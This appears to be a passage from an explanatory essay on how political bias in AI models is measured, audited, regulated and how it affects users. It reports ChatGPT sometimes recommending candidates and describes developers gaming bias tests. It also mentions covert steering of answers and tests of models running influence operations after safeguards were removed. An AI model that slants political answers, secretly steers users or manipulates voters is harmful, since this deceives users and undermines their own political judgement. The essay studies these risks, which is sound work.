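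To check the grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a subsample, and the two graders agreed 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time, which Anthropic takes as a sign that models are more consistent. But graders often agree by chance when most pairs pass. The six models passed about 90% of the time on average, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the choice of grader mattered most for Llama 4, which had the lowest score in the table. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't engage with the request.

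Anthropic counts acknowledging opposing views in a model's favour, but this measure works against stance control. Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Doing so probably helps someone trying to understand an issue. But a model that added a fair paragraph for the opposition to every persuasive essay would do well on this measure and badly on the stance test that Li and colleagues used.

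### Equal effort can misrepresent both sides

The even-handedness grader compares a model's two answers with each other, without input from people who hold either view. Suppose people on each side of a question have ten reasons for their view. One model gives five equally detailed reasons for each side, but only one of the five on each side is a reason people hold. A second model gives eight of the reasons people hold on one side and four on the other.

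| | Coverage, side A | Coverage, side B | Validity, both sides | Equal effort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Second model | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | No |

The second model represents both sides far better, yet the first would get the better score for even-handedness.

The test may even reward unfaithful answers. Its grader looks for similar strength of evidence in both answers, but people on opposite sides don't always rely on evidence to the same degree. The case for mandatory organ donation rests largely on how many patients it would save, while a religious objection may rest on what people owe to the dead, which has little to do with statistics. An accurate account of both positions would contain more evidence for the first. A developer who trained a model to score higher on the test might therefore get religious arguments padded with figures about cost, which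 some people who hold the view would not recognise as theirs.

The test is still a good check on whether an assistant gives equal help to a nurse who opposes an opt-out law and a colleague who supports it. But passing it is not evidence that the assistant could pass an ideological Turing test, which would need judges from each side.

### OpenAI's test and what outsiders find

OpenAI's 2025 test mostly examines answers to people who haven't asked for a particular side. It has about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics with five wordings each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. For example, a neutrally worded conservative prompt about the border with Mexico asks about the costs of leaving it open, while the charged conservative version begins by describing an invasion.

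In OpenAI's evaluation, GPT-5 grades each response from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user hadn't asked for that, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero.

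OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of responses are about politics, because the total includes answers about things like recipes and spreadsheet formulas. Up to 1% of political responses could be biased if they made up 1% of the total, and up to 10% could be if they made up 0.1%. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions.

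The test leaves out web search, which matters a lot in practice. CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes a Princeton audit of ChatGPT around the 2026 US midterm elections. Participants in five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT the same questions through their own accounts, twice with its memory of past chats on and twice with it off. The audit included 160 people before the vote and 167 about a week after.

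Before the election, when people gave a priority, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for, ChatGPT named a preferred candidate in 2 of 576 answers. Afterwards, when people asked whom they should have voted for, it did so in 34 of 616, mostly favouring Democrats. Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies official voting information, appeared as a source in 78% of the voting-advice answers before the election and in none after it. The researchers can't tell whether the end of the election or the past tense of the question caused these changes. In either case, a test that a developer ran before the vote would have missed them.

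Turning memory on moved answers only slightly towards the participant's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations before the election and 0.08 after it. The shift after the election was not quite statistically significant. In the prompt audits, by contrast, a single sentence stating the asker's politics could change which party's voters a model resembled. On repeated news questions, two model judges rated the answers about 0.9 points towards the Democratic side on a scale from −3 to +3, both before and after the election. Some of the audit questions were about the current Republican administration, so the judges may have scored unflattering news as slant.

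How partisan a model looks depends heavily on whom researchers compare it with. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 43 models vote on 1,221 bills from Congress, rule on 1,749 Supreme Court cases and answer 46 questions from a survey of 60,000 voters. They used methods from political science that place people who vote alike close together. Most models fell between the parties on the main left–right dimension when compared with members of Congress, but every model fell on the Democratic side when compared with voters, and the most liberal were well to the left of the average strong Democrat.

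Models with moderate overall scores also took strong positions on single issues. About half of the models' positions on particular issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Mistral Large, for example, took liberal positions on healthcare and abortion and a strongly conservative one on policing.

Much of the lean seems to come from post-training. In three model families, the pretrained versions mostly scored near the political centre, while the assistants built from them scored close to strong Democrats. The assistants' answers were also more consistently partisan. If a respondent's answers are coded +1 for conservative and −1 for liberal, and a share $p$ of them are conservative, their variance is

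$$4p(1-p)$$

The median voter's variance was 0.79, which means that 12 or 13 of the 46 answers went against the voter's usual side. The 43 models averaged 0.60, which means 8 or 9 such answers. Holding conservative views on most issues and liberal views on a few is common among voters and apparently less common among models.

The researchers got these scores by telling the models to pretend to be a voter, judge or legislator and choose an answer. When they asked for answers "as an LLM" instead, several models declined to take a position. Forcing a choice can therefore reveal a lean that an assistant may not otherwise show, and the lean may matter less to users if they never see it.

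### Neutrality rules for the US government's models

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy and an admission of uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output, unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. This exception seems to allow a model to argue whichever side an official requests. The order's stated target was narrower than its wording. In *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the White House named diversity, equity and inclusion as the kind of ideology behind biased output.

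In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, turned the principles into contract terms. Agencies must ask sellers for documents such as usage policies and descriptions of the model, and may ask for more, including the results of bias tests. OMB gives the example of testing a model with pairs of prompts on political topics. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own mandatory rules in May.

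Agencies have since diverged. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, issued a clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements, after commenters objected. Sellers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using it at any time.

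The Pentagon kept the original language. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that an October 20 memo calls compliance mandatory and provides template contract terms. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output.

Hickok (2026) objects that OMB lets vendors evaluate themselves and scrutinizes existing contracts only weakly. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that OMB's rules remain in force. The new Congress can investigate the rules and withhold funding, but it could hardly replace them without the president's signature.

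None of the documents on OMB's list shows whether people on either side of an issue would accept a model's account of their views. A vendor could satisfy an agency with paired-prompt scores, which measure whether a model puts equal effort into opposing requests. "Unsolicited ideological content" is harder to test for, because officials have to decide what counts, and their decisions would probably vary between administrations.

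### What happens to people who talk to these models

Aldahoul and colleagues followed their measurements with a randomised experiment in which American voters discussed a policy issue with a model. On average, voters' attitudes moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's measured position. That shift is at least as large as the effect of professional campaign advertising.

The average combines two very different results. When the researchers instructed a model to argue one side, attitudes moved by over 10 points more than in conversations without such an instruction. Without the instruction, they detected no persuasive effect, and their margin of error excluded even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. So the lean in a model's default answers, which most of the audits measure, did not detectably change these voters' attitudes in one conversation.

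People who followed the news or were interested in politics were no harder to persuade than anyone else. However, people changed their views less when a model argued against their own party.

In other settings a model can take a side without persuading anyone. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans write down their position on an issue they cared about, then discuss it with a GPT-4.1 chatbot for up to four exchanges. They randomly assigned the chatbot's party and whether it agreed with the participant, so a Democrat might meet a Republican chatbot that shared the Democrat's view of tariffs.

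Participants' own positions did not shift measurably in any condition, but their feelings about the parties did. Before the conversation, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other averaged 47.5 points. Compared with a chatbot that shared the participant's party and opinion, one from the other party that agreed with the participant narrowed the gap by 5.3 points, mostly by making people warmer towards the other party. A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed narrowed it by 3.1 points, mainly by making people like their own party less. Participants found these unexpected conversations less satisfying, and almost all the effects had disappeared when 1,627 of them answered a follow-up survey at least four weeks later.

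Two differences between the experiments could explain why only one changed opinions. People probably hold firmer views on an issue they chose themselves and have just written about. The models' instructions also differed: Aldahoul and colleagues told their steered models to argue a case, while the chatbots in the polarisation study were told to stay civil.

The polarisation study also shows why chatbots should represent a party's views accurately, even when nobody changes their mind. After talking with one agreeable chatbot from the other party, people placed that party about 11 points closer to their own view than the comparison group did. The chatbot's opinion was randomly assigned, so it was no evidence of what Republicans or Democrats think. A chatbot that caricatured its party could presumably make that party's views seem further from people's own than they are, at least for a few weeks.

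### Help with a letter, or a campaign

The harm in one-sided text depends mostly on who chose the side and who reads the result. The nurse writing to parliament chose the side, but in the steered conversations the researchers chose it, and the people whose opinions moved had no say. A company or campaign that writes an assistant's system prompt could also choose a side without giving its users a say.

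If a campaign's chatbot talked to 5% of voters and moved their support for a policy by 10 points, overall support would change by half a point. That would matter only in a close contest, and only if the change lasted until people voted. An assistant with many more users could change overall support more while moving each user less, which is the argument for making assistants reticent by default.

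Refusing to write persuasive text at all would be a poor way to prevent this. Debate tuning is cheap, and a campaign could run a tuned open model itself, outside any developer's control. The nurse is much less likely to do so. Anthropic's approach is to allow ordinary campaign writing and refuse deception. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 election prompts, half of them legitimate and half harmful. In longer simulated conversations, in which someone tries step by step to run an influence operation with fake personas or invented content, Opus 4.7 scored 94% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 90%. A separate test measured whether models could run such a campaign on their own. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks after Anthropic removed its safeguards.

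Telling readers who set the side would protect them, and the nurse would lose nothing. The executive order takes a similar approach in its exception for judgements that users can readily see, but it covers only models that the government buys. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed going further. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* reports that the agency wants to act against companies that present a system as accurate while secretly steering its answers towards some other goal. Public comments closed on July 31, 2026, and the agency had not set a date for a final policy. Assistants already give different answers to the same question, and the agency has no test that separates a deliberate slant from an honest mistake.
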